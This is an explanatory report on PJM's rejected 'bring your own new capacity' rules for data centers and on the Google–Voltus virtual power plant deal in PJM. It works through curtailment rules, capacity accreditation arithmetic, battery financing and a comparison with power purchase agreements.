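For power plants, PJM's definition of "new" capacity covered new plants, upgrades that added capacity, and plants that had retired by April 10, 2026 and were returning to service. The July summary excluded plants whose owners had delayed retiring them.

On October 6, Google signed a deal with the power company Constellation to buy 890 MW from upgrades at 11 nuclear units and 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants, according to *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026). The upgrades would probably have qualified as BYONC if they also secured the necessary grid connection rights, but the 2,700 MW from existing plants would not have.

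A VPP has no construction date, so PJM used each site's history to decide whether it was new. In the July summary, a site was new if nobody had registered it with PJM as demand response for 2026/27 or 2027/28. In the August letter, a site was new if it had neither supported a capacity commitment nor reduced the amount of capacity PJM needed in any delivery year through 2026/27. The table applies both tests to four invented sites.

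| Site | July summary | August letter |
|---|---|---|
| A home that has never taken part in a PJM program | Counts | Counts |
| A warehouse that sold demand response until 2020 and then stopped | Counts | Does not count |
| A factory that sells demand response for the first time in 2027/28 | Does not count | Counts |
| A supermarket that has sold demand response since 2024 and adds a battery in 2028 | The amount added by the battery counts | Apparently does not count |

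The last row could have mattered most to Voltus. In July, PJM counted the capacity added by new batteries and generators at sites that had already registered. The August letter doesn't mention this allowance when it describes the test for demand-side capacity. If the final rules had also omitted it, a new battery at one of Voltus's existing customers would not have counted as new capacity for a data center, while a thermostat that a household had owned for years would have counted as long as the household was new to PJM.

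PJM wanted to stop sellers from repackaging existing capacity, and it can easily check a site's history against its own records. But that history is only a rough measure of what anyone has built. Voltus has said its early BYOC projects will build on resources it already has in an area, so some of its most readily available megawatts might have failed a test based on site history.

The August letter is also inconsistent about demand response. In one passage, PJM proposes requiring the load-serving entity for a new large load to designate new generation or storage equal to the load's peak, with no mention of demand response. A few pages later, it accepts demand response as BYONC. PJM clearly meant to include VPPs, but a utility's lawyers would have wanted the two passages reconciled before the utility relied on a VPP.

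### Ten years at a price of zero

Once a seller had matched its capacity with a data center, it would have to offer that capacity in PJM's auctions at a price of zero for ten consecutive delivery years. A zero-price offer is guaranteed to be accepted, and the seller still receives the clearing price.

In most of PJM, Voltus would therefore have had to offer Google's capacity in the auction, whatever route it uses now. PJM expected this to leave everyone else's price unchanged, because the data center's demand and its new capacity would enter the auction together.

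Data centers served by utilities that opt out of the auction would have been exempt from IRAS, but those utilities would not have been allowed to serve them by contracting for more existing generation than they already had before June 2027.

Ten years is a long time for a VPP because households move, and factories close or change their equipment. The seller would have to show every year that it could still deliver the nominal megawatts it had in the first year. Google's three-year agreement from June would not have supported a ten-year promise on its own, but the commitment through 2040 could have.

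PJM let sellers of demand response transfer the rest of their ten-year term to other new capacity, an option it did not give power plants. A data center might use a VPP for its first four years and a new gas plant for the next six. PJM called this a "bridge to power," which is close to how Guernsey had pitched BYOC. After the transfer, the sites in the original VPP could never serve as BYONC again. The option covers replacing one block of capacity with another, but PJM's letter leaves it unclear what would happen when a few hundred households dropped out of a VPP and others took their place.

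The rules would also have removed much of the buyer's accreditation risk. PJM would have fixed the accredited value of BYONC in its first year, so a VPP would have covered the same amount of data center load even if PJM later lowered its rating for demand response.

The data center would keep its exemption and continue running even if its VPP performed badly on the day. The VPP's seller would face PJM's usual penalties. The data center would lose the exemption only if the capacity failed to materialize for the delivery year. This rule was generous to data centers, given that demand response delivered 72% of its commitment in June 2025.

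Several data centers could share one VPP, and one data center could combine several VPPs with power plants, as long as nobody counted the same megawatt twice. A buyer could also reserve capacity for later growth. But once PJM had matched BYONC with a data center, the capacity had to stay with that site until the site closed permanently.

The deadlines were tight. For 2027/28, utilities or other parties had to report the match by April 1, 2027, and provide proof of a contract a month earlier, according to the July summary. For 2029/30, the reporting deadline was October 20, 2026, 50 days before the auction PJM had scheduled for December 9. That was only eight days after PJM wanted the rules to take effect, although matches made in time for the smaller auctions that follow had a later deadline.

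#### No rule about location

PJM did not require the new capacity to be in any particular location. A VPP in Chicago could have covered a data center in Virginia, though states and utilities could add their own restrictions. In the July summary, PJM acknowledged that some members disagreed, but argued that it already plans the transmission system so that generation anywhere in the region can reach customers throughout it.

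That argument is weakest in a local shortage. In PJM's August letter, Christopher Pilong, who directs operations planning, gives the example of an overloaded transmission route in West Virginia that limits the power reaching Dominion's territory. Cutting demand in another zone might do nothing for Dominion, so PJM would order IRAS reductions only where they helped. A Virginia data center with a VPP in Chicago would be exempt from that order, and its VPP would be in the wrong place to make up for the reduction the data center avoided.

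Without a location rule, BYONC would have been much easier to buy, because Voltus could have recruited customers wherever that was cheapest. But each megawatt would have helped the grid less in the areas where data centers are concentrated.

### What a 200 MW data center would have needed

PJM's formula starts with the data center's peak load and subtracts the load that its new capacity can cover:

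- uncovered load = peak load − (accredited new capacity ÷ Forecast Pool Requirement)

The Forecast Pool Requirement converts a megawatt of peak demand into the accredited capacity that PJM needs to serve it. PJM recalculates it for each auction by multiplying one plus the reserve margin by the average rating of the region's resources. With a reserve margin of 20% and an assumed average rating of 77.5%, it would be 1.20 × 0.775 = 0.93. It can be below one, despite the reserve, because an accredited megawatt is more dependable than a typical megawatt of installed capacity.

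To cover a 200 MW data center completely at PJM's current 90% rating for demand response:

- accredited capacity = 200 MW × 0.93 = 186 MW
- promised cuts in demand = 186 MW ÷ 0.90 = about 207 MW

Changing the assumed factor by 0.01 would move the first result by 2 MW. The data center would need about 326 MW of stand-alone four-hour batteries to reach the same accredited total. If the VPP consisted entirely of thermostats that each saved one kilowatt, Voltus would need to recruit about 207,000 homes.

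Google's June agreement was for up to 100 MW. If all of that was accredited and came from new sites, it would have covered about 108 MW of the data center, leaving 92 MW exposed to IRAS.

How much demand an uncovered data center had to cut would depend on how much other uncovered load there was. PJM would limit IRAS to the region's capacity shortfall or the total uncovered load, whichever was smaller. The 2028/29 shortfall of 6,831 accredited megawatts converts to about 8,800 MW at the assumed average rating. If uncovered new data centers totaled 12,000 MW, PJM could call on at most 73% of that load. A utility that divided its share evenly would then cut the 200 MW data center by up to 147 MW. If uncovered new data centers totaled only 5,000 MW, PJM could call on their entire load.

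Cutting 147 MW for seven hours would cost about $0.9 million, at the $900 per idle megawatt-hour estimated earlier for data center hardware. The demand response call of June 24, 2025 lasted that long in the first zones. Three such days a year would cost about $2.8 million. Backup generators and the hourly credit would reduce the loss.

Buying 186 MW of accredited capacity at the latest auction price costs about $22 million a year, but the seller would recover that amount from the auction, so the data center's net cost would be any premium it paid above the auction price. On these assumptions, it could pay a premium of about 13% before the exemption cost more than it saved. Staying uncovered would not have lowered the data center's capacity bill, because PJM planned to add IRAS cuts back into its calculation of peak load for capacity.

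Avoiding IRAS would have been worth a modest premium, unless shortages became frequent or the lost computing was worth far more than the idle hardware. A company running a search engine or a hospital's records might value protection from being cut off with ten minutes' warning much more highly. But BYONC would not have connected anyone sooner, because PJM explicitly allowed large loads to connect without new capacity. Faster connection, the main benefit Voltus advertises for BYOC, would still have depended on the local utility.

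### Why FERC rejected the plan

FERC objected mainly that PJM lacked the authority to impose the rules. FERC regulates wholesale power markets and interstate transmission, while states regulate retail sales to final customers. A data center that buys electricity from its local utility is usually a retail customer. Gayed quotes FERC's findings that several provisions would "place obligations directly on eligible new large loads" and "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed."

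PJM anticipated this objection and devoted much of its letter to arguing that IRAS would work like any other emergency order, in which PJM tells a utility how much demand to cut and the utility chooses the customers. But PJM would also have calculated how many megawatts of each data center's demand had no new capacity behind them, and a data center could have reduced that number only by satisfying PJM's rules or receiving a share of the backstop purchase. Arguably, then, the choice of customers would not have been left entirely to the states.

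*FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC also found the plan may be discriminatory. PJM had argued that new large loads are a separate class because their arrival is causing the shortage. The cutoff date weakens that argument because it would treat identical loads differently. A 100 MW data center that opened in May 2027 would keep ordinary service, while an identical one nearby that opened in July would be among the first to lose power, though both add the same demand to the same grid.

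FERC has accepted similar power cuts in other cases. PJM pointed to the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, where some large loads can connect if they accept interruptions until enough capacity is in place. In June 2026, FERC agreed that certain data centers built beside power plants in PJM could have their power cut before demand response is used. Those data centers use an interruptible transmission service that carries no generation capacity charges. The likely difference is that a wholesale transmission customer chooses that service on the data center's behalf, whereas IRAS would have applied automatically to every new large load without enough BYONC.

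Regulators accepted two parts of the plan, the 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of such loads, effective October 12. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) called them "two small pieces," but the registry should make duplicate requests for the same project easier to find by recording each load's location, opening date and expected demand in one place.

None of the reported objections concerned PJM's definition of new capacity. FERC did not rule that demand response could not adequately replace a power plant or that ten years was too long. PJM can file a revised plan and may well reuse parts of the test.

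### The stalled purchase and the November filings

PJM planned a one-time purchase of capacity, called the Reliability Backstop Procurement, with contracts of up to 15 years. New large loads would have received credit against IRAS for their share of it, so a data center could have gained some protection without signing its own contract.

PJM planned to take offers from September 30 to October 21. On September 29, FERC accepted the purchase but suspended it until February 28, 2027, pending a review of who should pay, according to Gayed. The commission approved the basic design, including an average price cap of $555 per megawatt-day, or about $203,000 per megawatt each year. That cap is 71% higher than the one in the latest regular auction.

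PJM wanted to charge each utility zone according to its forecast growth in large loads between 2026/27 and 2028/29, and to keep those shares fixed for 15 years. If a zone expected ten data centers and got four, its customers could be left paying for capacity meant for the other six. The Energy Department raised a related concern in October and recommended tracking whether projects open, shrink or get canceled, so that the customers responsible for new generation pay for it (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

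By November the planned purchase had shrunk. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the revised version could be as small as 630 MW, down from an initial target of 6,800 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Some of the earlier demand may have been speculative. Utilities also had a new reason for caution, since a high forecast could now leave them with a 15-year bill. A purchase of 630 MW would cover less than a tenth of the shortfall in the latest auction, leaving much more for private contracts to cover if the data centers are built.

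PJM and other grid operators made another round of filings in November, responding to orders FERC issued in June. FERC (2026) had described "a host of urgent challenges" in serving large loads while keeping electricity reliable and affordable. PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators' filings focused on flexible loads, cost transparency and rules for bringing capacity.

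PJM had said in August that it would also propose transmission services for data centers willing to limit how much power they draw from the grid. Those services would reward data centers for their own flexibility, so they would offer little to a company like Google, which would rather pay other customers to cut demand.

### What a BYOC contract gives its buyer now

As of early December 2026, a BYOC contract gives its buyer no special legal status under PJM's rules. IRAS never took effect, so the buyer has no exemption from it to claim. The buyer also doesn't get a faster connection or priority in a shortage. Its capacity carries the same rights and obligations as any other demand response that PJM accredits.

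A buyer can still negotiate with a utility, which may agree to connect a data center earlier if the data center brings accredited capacity. A state may also approve a special tariff with those terms. Such an agreement could be legally binding, but the right to earlier connection would come from the utility's contract or the state's tariff and would not extend to data centers elsewhere in PJM. Google and Voltus have not announced such an agreement.

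The SEJ news summary *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) reports that FERC's decision left the matter largely to the states. Virginia, which has the most to decide, had already started in June, when its utility regulator and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, promised to draft model rules by February 1, 2027. The rules would let utilities cut power to designated large customers, or make them use backup generators, once PJM had exhausted its other options.

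Those options include demand response. Under the Virginia plan, VPPs would act before data centers had to, the reverse of the order PJM wanted. Every large customer would then benefit from a bigger VPP, even if it hadn't helped pay for it. Unless the states exempt customers that bring capacity, Google would be paying for protection that its competitors also receive.

A contract might also help a company show it is keeping the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, though a VPP is a weaker example than Google's nuclear deal because the pledge refers to power plants. The contract could become more valuable if PJM or a state later adopts a test like BYONC. A buyer preparing for that would favor sites with no history in PJM's programs, a term of at least ten years, and capacity close to its data centers.

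PJM currently has no legal definition of "new" capacity for these contracts, so the press can describe a Google–Voltus project as "bring your own new capacity" even if it includes, for example, a warehouse that has sold demand response since 2015.

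## The expansion to more than 1 GW in October 2026

On October 22, 2026, Google and Voltus announced that Google would fund 1,070 MW in PJM on top of the 100 MW from June. In *Google funds a 1GW virtual power plant with Voltus in PJM*, Stan (2026) quotes Ellen Zuckerman, Google's head of energy market development for the Americas, describing the deal as "expanding our initial commitment tenfold." The new total of 1,170 MW is nearly twelve times the June figure. Guernsey told St. John that the companies had always intended the first 100 MW as a start.

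### The terms and who stated them

The joint announcement gives the size of the deal. Most of the other known terms come from Guernsey's interviews with reporters.

| Term | Who stated it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 1,070 MW in addition to June's 100 MW | Google and Voltus, in their announcement | Whether the megawatts are accredited, and whether the figure is a maximum |
| Commitments through 2040 | Guernsey, to St. John; also reported by Heatmap | Whether Google, the participants or both must stay until then |
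| Only carbon-free resources, with no fossil-fueled backup generators | Guernsey, to St. John | How Voltus will check |
| Capacity beyond what Voltus already bids into PJM's auction | Guernsey, to St. John | Which auction's bids Voltus uses as the starting point |

The two reports of the 2040 date describe different promises. St. John reports that Voltus is securing commitments from homes and businesses to cut their demand or supply battery power through 2040, while Heatmap reports that Google and Voltus extended their own commitment to that year. Both promises may exist. The contract would work best with both, because otherwise Google could stop paying halfway through the participants' commitments, or participants could leave and Voltus would have to keep replacing them.

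Guernsey argues that long commitments, which most demand response programs don't ask for, help Google as well as the participants. Google can show utilities and state regulators that the capacity will still be there in the 2030s.

The carbon-free term excludes some resources that PJM accepts, such as diesel generators that may run only in a declared emergency. When a factory starts its own generator, its utility meter records the same drop in grid power as if the factory had stopped a production line. To enforce the term, Voltus would have to inspect sites or collect data from the generators. The term applies only to the VPP. St. John notes that Google has gone along with utilities' plans to build gigawatts of fossil-fueled generation for data centers.

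In the last term, Guernsey compares the new capacity with Voltus's own bids, so a warehouse that now sells demand response through a rival aggregator would be new to Voltus but not to PJM.

If the 1,170 MW is accredited capacity, Voltus needs about 1,300 MW of promised cuts at PJM's current 90% rating. If it is the nominal amount of promised cuts, PJM would credit about 1,053 MW. Both accredited totals exceed 1 GW, but they differ by about 117 MW, which is more than the June agreement.

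### What Google and Voltus have not disclosed

The companies have not published the contract, and the press coverage does not give a price. At the latest auction price, 1,170 MW of accredited capacity would be worth about $139 million a year. The same capacity would have earned about $12 million in 2024/25 and, by PJM's estimate, would earn about $237 million in 2028/29 without a price cap.

Guernsey told Latitude Media in June that BYOC gives projects a long-term, fixed price signal. If Google's price is fixed through 2040, Google would overpay whenever the auction price fell below it and save money whenever the auction price rose above it. The companies may instead have agreed on a price that follows the auction price, perhaps with a minimum, which would leave more of the risk with Voltus and its participants.

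The companies have also not disclosed what Voltus would owe Google for delivering too little capacity, or what a business would owe Voltus for dropping out in 2033. If Voltus delivered 900 MW of accredited capacity instead of 1,170 MW, and had already sold the missing 270 MW in PJM's auction, it would owe PJM about $38 million for the year at the current price.

Google and Voltus also have not said whether either company can leave the contract early. Over such a long period, Google might cancel a data center, or PJM might change its rules in a way that makes demand response earn far less. A bank lending money for a battery would want to know whether Google could stop paying in either case.

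Google also hasn't said which data centers benefit. Zuckerman spoke only generally about supporting the region's reliability and bringing money to local communities. Until Google names a site or a utility, outsiders can't tell who will count the megawatts or whether the VPP will be on the same side of a transmission bottleneck as the data centers.

### When the capacity might arrive

Heatmap writes that the companies plan to add the gigawatt over the next three or four years, while St. John writes that Google hasn't shared a timeline. Both could be accurate if three or four years is Voltus's working estimate and Google hasn't publicly committed to dates.

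Under Heatmap's schedule, Voltus would finish in late 2029 or late 2030, so it would have to add about 270 to 360 MW a year. A business that joined in mid-2027 would receive payments for about thirteen years, and one that joined in mid-2030 for about ten, just enough to cover the ten-year obligation PJM had proposed for new capacity.

If Voltus can recruit only a couple of hundred megawatts in each territory, as Guernsey suggested in 2025, it would need about six territories to reach 1,170 MW. Voltus will therefore probably spread the VPP across much of PJM, even if Google would prefer it near particular data centers.

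The plan would also reverse a recent decline in the demand response that aggregators offer in PJM's auctions, which has fallen by about 1,600 MW since 2024/25. The 1,300 MW of promised cuts equals about 17% of what aggregators offered in the latest auction.

Guernsey says the first phase is oversubscribed, which suggests that recruitment is going well. But Voltus hasn't said how large the surplus is or how much of it is under binding contract. Finding another 1,070 MW will be much harder.

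### Where the megawatts are to come from

Voltus has always relied mainly on businesses. *Voltus Just Raised $225 Million to Pay You to Shift* (Shah, 2026) gives typical examples, such as a factory moving a production run from Friday to Saturday, or a large store dimming its lights and letting the temperature rise by a degree. A typical customer receives a quarterly check worth about 20% of its electricity bill. For some, the payments exceed half the bill, and for a few they cover all of it. These figures include every program Voltus runs, so they don't show what a participant in Google's VPP will earn.

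Businesses like these can join quickly because they already own the equipment. But many of those willing to take part probably already do, through Voltus or a competitor, and Google's contract is supposed to go beyond Voltus's existing bids. Voltus therefore has to recruit businesses that have so far said no, get larger cuts in power use from its current customers, or find capacity elsewhere.

#### Homes

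Voltus relies partly on other companies for capacity from homes. Its February agreement with Octopus covers thermostats, electric vehicles and home batteries in PJM, the Midwest, New York and California, according to Voltus (2026). In return, Voltus will invite its customers to join VPPs that Octopus runs for utilities. The companies did not say how many megawatts Octopus would supply.

A household with a thermostat has little to lose by joining, but it adds very little capacity. If the thermostat cuts demand by one kilowatt when PJM calls for a reduction, it provides 0.9 kW of accredited capacity, worth about $108 a year at $120,000 per megawatt. Voltus and Octopus would each take a share of that before the household received anything. Voltus would need 1.3 million homes to reach 1,300 MW with thermostats alone.

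According to Sunrun, its August agreement with Voltus covers "a portion" of its thousands of home solar and battery systems in PJM and MISO. Sunrun's announcement did not give a figure in megawatts. If Sunrun contributed 10,000 batteries and each supplied 3 kW for four hours, they would provide 30 MW, less than 3% of the capacity Google has agreed to fund.

Sunrun told investors that the results could suffer if too few customers enroll, if the batteries don't respond accurately, or if PJM's rules change. The agreement helps Voltus because many of the batteries are already installed in homes. Sunrun sells its systems by subscription with no upfront cost, so Voltus doesn't have to persuade those households to buy anything.

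#### New batteries at businesses

Voltus expects much of its growth to come from batteries at commercial and industrial sites. On June 10, eight days after announcing the first Google agreement, it bought Brightfield AI, a startup whose software plans battery projects. According to Voltus (2026), businesses and industry use 60% of US electricity but host less than 1% of the country's installed battery capacity. The company attributes this low share to the effort of finding customers, the difficulty of evaluating sites and the cost of batteries.

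Brightfield's software deals mainly with the first two obstacles. It takes a building's record of electricity use, or estimates one where no data exist, then chooses a battery size and calculates the project's cost. Tim Hade, Brightfield's chief executive, told Latitude Media that a developer normally needs six to eight weeks to go from a first conversation to a full proposal. The software produces one in minutes. Voltus already has detailed data for many of its customers, so it can screen a large number of buildings without visiting them.

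Guernsey said Voltus would use the software to put batteries at thousands of buildings over the next few years, with PJM as the priority. Contractors will build the projects, and faster proposals won't shorten construction. Each site may still need permits and approval from its local utility. Brightfield was only about a year old when Voltus bought it, and neither company has published figures on how many of Brightfield's proposals led to working batteries.

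Voltus plans to start with its existing customers. This makes commercial sense, but it complicates the claim that Google's capacity is additional. If a supermarket already sells 500 kW of demand response and then installs a battery that lets it cut another 500 kW, only the second 500 kW goes beyond Voltus's earlier bids. Voltus would need to measure the two amounts separately. PJM's August proposal would apparently not have counted even the battery's 500 kW.

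### The $225 million funding round

Voltus announced on October 8 that it had raised $225 million. Dina (2026), in *'Electricity is now the constraint'*, reports that Generation Investment Management, which Al Gore co-founded, led the round. The co-leads were Activate Capital and Vitol, an energy trading company. Voltus expects to reach 20 GW by 2030 as it expands BYOC and connects more batteries.

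Voltus hadn't planned to raise money in 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Voltus raised $225M one day before FERC closed PJM's data-center fast lane* (2026). It had expected to buy batteries, sign a few contracts with large data center companies and fund its growth from profits. Guernsey said that by the spring, as Voltus was signing BYOC contracts, it was clear that the company should move faster. Her use of the plural suggests that Voltus has buyers besides Google, although it has not named any. The company did not disclose its valuation.

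Voltus managed 8.5 GW at the time of the announcement. It would have to add almost 3 GW a year to reach 20 GW, about three times the pace that Guernsey described in October 2025. Google's VPP would supply about a tenth of the total increase, so Voltus would need many more buyers or much more capacity to sell in ordinary markets.

### Why the length of the contract matters

A long contract matters most for equipment that has not yet been bought, because a business that borrows to buy a battery has to repay the loan over many years. Trabish (2026), in *What Google’s virtual power plant in PJM says about the race*, reports that Guernsey has therefore compared these contracts to power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts for the output of wind and solar farms.

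The following example is illustrative. It assumes that one accredited megawatt earns $120,000 a year, close to what PJM's last two auctions paid, and that payments arrive at the end of each year. It also assumes a discount rate of 8%, which means that $108 received a year from now is worth $100 today. The value today of *n* annual payments is:

- value today = annual payment × (1 − 1.08⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.08
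- three years: $120,000 × 2.577 = about $309,000
- thirteen years: $120,000 × 7.904 = about $948,000

The longer contract lasts more than four times as long but is worth only about three times as much, because later payments are discounted more heavily.

Voltus has not published what its batteries cost. If PJM gives a four-hour battery the same 90% rating as other demand response, one accredited megawatt requires 1.11 MW of batteries that hold about 4.4 MWh. At an assumed $400 per kilowatt-hour, fully installed at a business, those batteries would cost about $1.8 million. The real cost would depend on the battery's size, the site and the wiring.

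Voltus would keep part of the $120,000, but the customer could also use the battery on ordinary days to reduce its electricity bill. Many utilities charge businesses according to their highest demand each month, which a battery can lower. The table assumes that the customer keeps 70% of the capacity payment and saves $80,000 a year on its bill for thirteen years, whichever contract it has.

| Income counted, per accredited MW | Three-year contract | Thirteen-year contract |
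|---|---|---|
| The full capacity payment | $309,000 (17% of battery cost) | $948,000 (53%) |
| The customer's 70% share | $216,000 (12%) | $664,000 (37%) |
| The customer's share plus bill savings | $849,000 (48%) | $1,296,000 (73%) |

These figures leave out maintenance and the battery's gradual loss of storage, yet the thirteen-year contract still doesn't cover the battery's assumed cost. The project would break even if the battery cost less than about $290 per kilowatt-hour under that contract, or less than about $190 under the three-year contract. The length of the contract determines whether the project breaks even only when the cost is between those two figures.

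A subsidy could bring many projects into that range. If a tax credit covered 30% of the cost, the battery's price would fall from $400 to $280 per kilowatt-hour. The customer would then gain slightly with the longer contract and lose about $400,000 per accredited megawatt with the shorter one.

A higher price would help too. The average price cap in PJM's stalled backstop purchase is $555 per megawatt-day. If Google paid that for thirteen years, the customer's share and bill savings would together be worth about $1.75 million, nearly the full unsubsidized cost of the battery. A three-year contract at the same price would leave the customer about $780,000 short.

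#### What happens after year three

The comparison makes the short contract look worse than it is, because the battery would still work when the contract ended and Voltus could keep selling the battery's capacity in PJM's auction. If the price stayed at $120,000, the following ten years would be worth another $639,000 before Voltus took its share, and the battery would earn the same total under either contract. If the price returned to its 2024/25 level, those ten years would be worth only about $56,000.

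The long contract's main benefit is therefore certainty, which may matter more to a lender than to the customer. A bank can't safely lend against $639,000 that might turn out to be $56,000. If Google has to keep paying, the bank may lend more and charge less interest. At a discount rate of 6% instead of 8%, thirteen years of full payments would be worth about $1.06 million.

Much of this benefit would disappear if Google could leave early. If the contract ran through 2040 but let Google cancel without penalty after five years, a cautious lender would count only the first five payments. Those are worth about $479,000, roughly half the value of all thirteen.

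#### Using one battery for two purposes

The bill savings in the example are also less certain than they look, because a customer can't use the same megawatt of battery capacity both to lower its capacity bill and to earn a capacity payment. PJM measures a customer's commitment from its share of the system peak. Suppose a factory draws 10 MW at the peak and can get down to 3 MW with the help of a 1 MW battery. It can sell a 7 MW reduction. If it also runs the battery at the system peak every summer to lower its capacity charges, its recorded peak falls to 9 MW, and it can sell only a 6 MW reduction the next year.

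Using the battery to lower the utility's monthly peak charge doesn't create that conflict unless the two peaks fall at the same time. But the battery still needs to hold a charge when PJM calls on it. If the factory empties it at 2 p.m. to limit its own peak and PJM calls at 3 p.m., Voltus will need to find the missing power elsewhere.

Long calls are another problem. A four-hour battery running at full power would have run out three hours before the end of the seven-hour call of June 24, 2025. Voltus could use different batteries in turn or combine them with businesses that can keep their demand down all afternoon. Covering all seven hours with batteries alone would require about 7.8 MWh for each accredited megawatt and raise the cost in the example from $1.8 million to $3.1 million.

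Building the whole 1,170 MW from four-hour batteries would cost about $2.1 billion at the assumed price. The entire $225 million funding round would buy enough batteries for about 127 MW of accredited capacity, and Voltus also has to pay for staff, software and metering equipment. Most of the money for new batteries would have to come from the businesses that host them, or from lenders and leasing companies that trust the contract. Without that money, Voltus will have to build most of Google's VPP from equipment that people already own.

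## How far the comparison with power purchase agreements holds

Trabish reported on October 19, 2026, that Guernsey had compared "bring your own new capacity" (BYONC) contracts to the power purchase agreements (PPAs) that "revolutionized" large solar and wind projects. Google and Voltus announced their expansion on October 22. FERC had rejected PJM's BYONC rules on October 9, so no rule was about to push data center companies into buying this kind of capacity. Corporate PPAs are an encouraging precedent for Voltus because companies signed them voluntarily.

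PPAs helped wind and solar mainly by making banks willing to lend. A developer with a long contract could borrow much of a project's cost before the project earned anything. Guernsey's comparison holds in this respect only if a lender can rely similarly on Google's promise to Voltus.

### How a PPA supports a loan

In a power purchase agreement (PPA), a buyer agrees to take a power project's output for many years, usually at a fixed price. Google signed one in May 2026 with the developer Enlight Renewable Energy for 200 MW from the Solstice solar project in Oklahoma, according to Renewable Watch's *Google and Voltus sign agreement for 100 MW virtual power plant*. It runs for 15 years and is a physical PPA, which means that Google buys the actual electricity.

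A solar farm costs a lot to build and little to run. The lender mostly wants to know whether the farm will have enough cash to make its loan payments every year. Take an invented 100 MW farm that produces 220,000 MWh a year, costs $1.8 million a year to run, and has a PPA at $40 per MWh:

- yearly income = 220,000 × $40 = $8.8 million
- cash available for loan payments = $8.8 million − $1.8 million = $7.0 million
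- largest yearly payment, if the lender wants $1.30 of cash for every $1 due = $5.4 million
- loan that this payment supports over 15 years at 6% interest = about $52 million

Without the PPA, a cautious lender might assume a market price of $25 and require $1.80 of cash for every $1 of debt payments due. The same farm could then borrow about $20 million, which is $32 million less than with the PPA.

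Many corporate PPAs are "virtual." KPMG describes a virtual PPA as a financial transaction with no physical transfer of energy. The farm sells its electricity on the wholesale market, and the farm and the buyer settle the difference between the market price and their agreed price. The table shows two months with an agreed price of $40 per MWh and output of 10,000 MWh.

| Month | Market price per MWh | Farm's market income | Settlement | Farm's total income |
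|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild April | $28 | $280,000 | Buyer pays farm $120,000 | $400,000 |
| Hot July | $65 | $650,000 | Farm pays buyer $250,000 | $400,000 |

The farm earns the same amount for every megawatt-hour, which suits its lender. The buyer takes on the price swings, but its electricity bill usually rises and falls with the same market price. In July the buyer pays more for power but receives $250,000 from the farm.

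A capacity contract could work the same way. Suppose Google guaranteed Voltus $325 per megawatt-day on 100 MW, and PJM's auction price fell back to its 2024/25 level of $28.92. Google would owe Voltus about $10.8 million for the year. A Google data center that needed 100 MW of capacity would save the same amount on capacity charges, compared with a price of $325, provided its supplier passed the lower price on. If the auction price instead rose to $555, Voltus would pay Google about $8.4 million, and Google's capacity charges would rise by the same amount. The guarantee would cost Google less than it appears to, because its largest payments to Voltus would come when its capacity charges were lowest. The companies have not disclosed whether their contract works this way.

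### What else wind and solar had

Until the late 1970s, American utilities built most of their own power plants, and an independent producer had no assured customer. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 required utilities to buy power from small renewable plants and from factories that generate electricity along with heat. The price was the utility's "avoided cost," or what it would otherwise have spent to produce or buy the same power. Long-term contracts under the law gave early wind developers, especially in California, evidence of future revenue to show lenders.

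Corporate buyers came much later. In 2010 Google agreed to buy the output of 114 MW of wind turbines in Iowa from NextEra Energy Resources for 20 years. It had no way to send the power to its own buildings, so it sold the electricity on the regional market and kept the certificates that prove the power was renewable. The turbines were already running when Google signed, but Google argued that the guaranteed income would help NextEra build more wind farms elsewhere.

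Companies signed PPAs for 46 GW of clean power in 2023 and 68 GW in 2024, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. The 1,170 MW that Google has agreed to fund through Voltus is less than 2% of the 2024 total.

Contracts were only part of the reason for that growth. Wind farms have received a federal tax credit for each megawatt-hour they generate since the 1990s, and since 2006 solar investors have been able to claim one worth up to 30% of a project's cost. More than half the states required utilities to buy a growing share of their power from renewable sources, and utilities signed many of their PPAs to comply. The cost of electricity from new large solar farms also fell by more than four-fifths between 2010 and 2020. PPAs let developers borrow to build, but without the tax credits, state requirements and falling costs, they would probably have built far less.

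VPPs benefit from some of the same conditions. Battery packs cost roughly a tenth of what they did in 2010, and businesses that install batteries can still claim a federal tax credit, although the credit for homeowners who buy their own expired at the end of 2025. But nothing requires a data center company to buy capacity from a VPP. PJM's rejected rules would have been the closest equivalent to the state renewable mandates, but they would still have let data centers go without new capacity if they accepted power cuts.

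#### Megawatt-hours and megawatts

The big technology companies also used their PPAs to buy energy rather than capacity. Janous, who ran energy at Microsoft, recalled on Latitude Media's podcast *Open Circuit* that the companies building cloud data centers in the 2010s used virtual PPAs to get as many megawatt-hours as they could. He said capacity was "an afterthought" because the grid had plenty of it and a typical data center needed only 50 or 100 MW.

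A solar farm the size of Solstice produces roughly 440,000 MWh a year. If it were in PJM, its 7% rating would give it 14 MW of accredited capacity. Google's first 100 MW from Voltus provides about seven times as much capacity but reduces demand by perhaps 3,000 MWh a year. Google would need almost 17 GW of solar panels in PJM to get 1,170 MW of accredited capacity.

The difference doesn't necessarily weaken the comparison, because a lender can work with any product that brings in a steady income. Guernsey made much the same point when Voltus launched BYOC. "We're expecting the markets to give us long-term price signals," she told Latitude Media, but she said hyperscalers, the largest data center companies, should be providing them. On that view, a PPA mattered because somebody with money promised a price for many years.

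PJM calculates accredited megawatts using a method it can change, whereas nobody can later revise the megawatt-hours that a solar farm's meter has recorded.

### Google's search for a seller

On an early 2026 episode of Latitude Media's *Open Circuit*, Golin, Google's former energy head, described Google's search for a VPP in PJM and said the industry "is just not there yet." Google ran its own request for proposals and talked to a dozen companies. Only Voltus would take the accreditation risk, find all the customers itself, and offer a contract that Golin said looked like "every other PPA we've ever signed." The others wanted Google to help recruit customers and to pay for much of the work of combining them and changing the rules.

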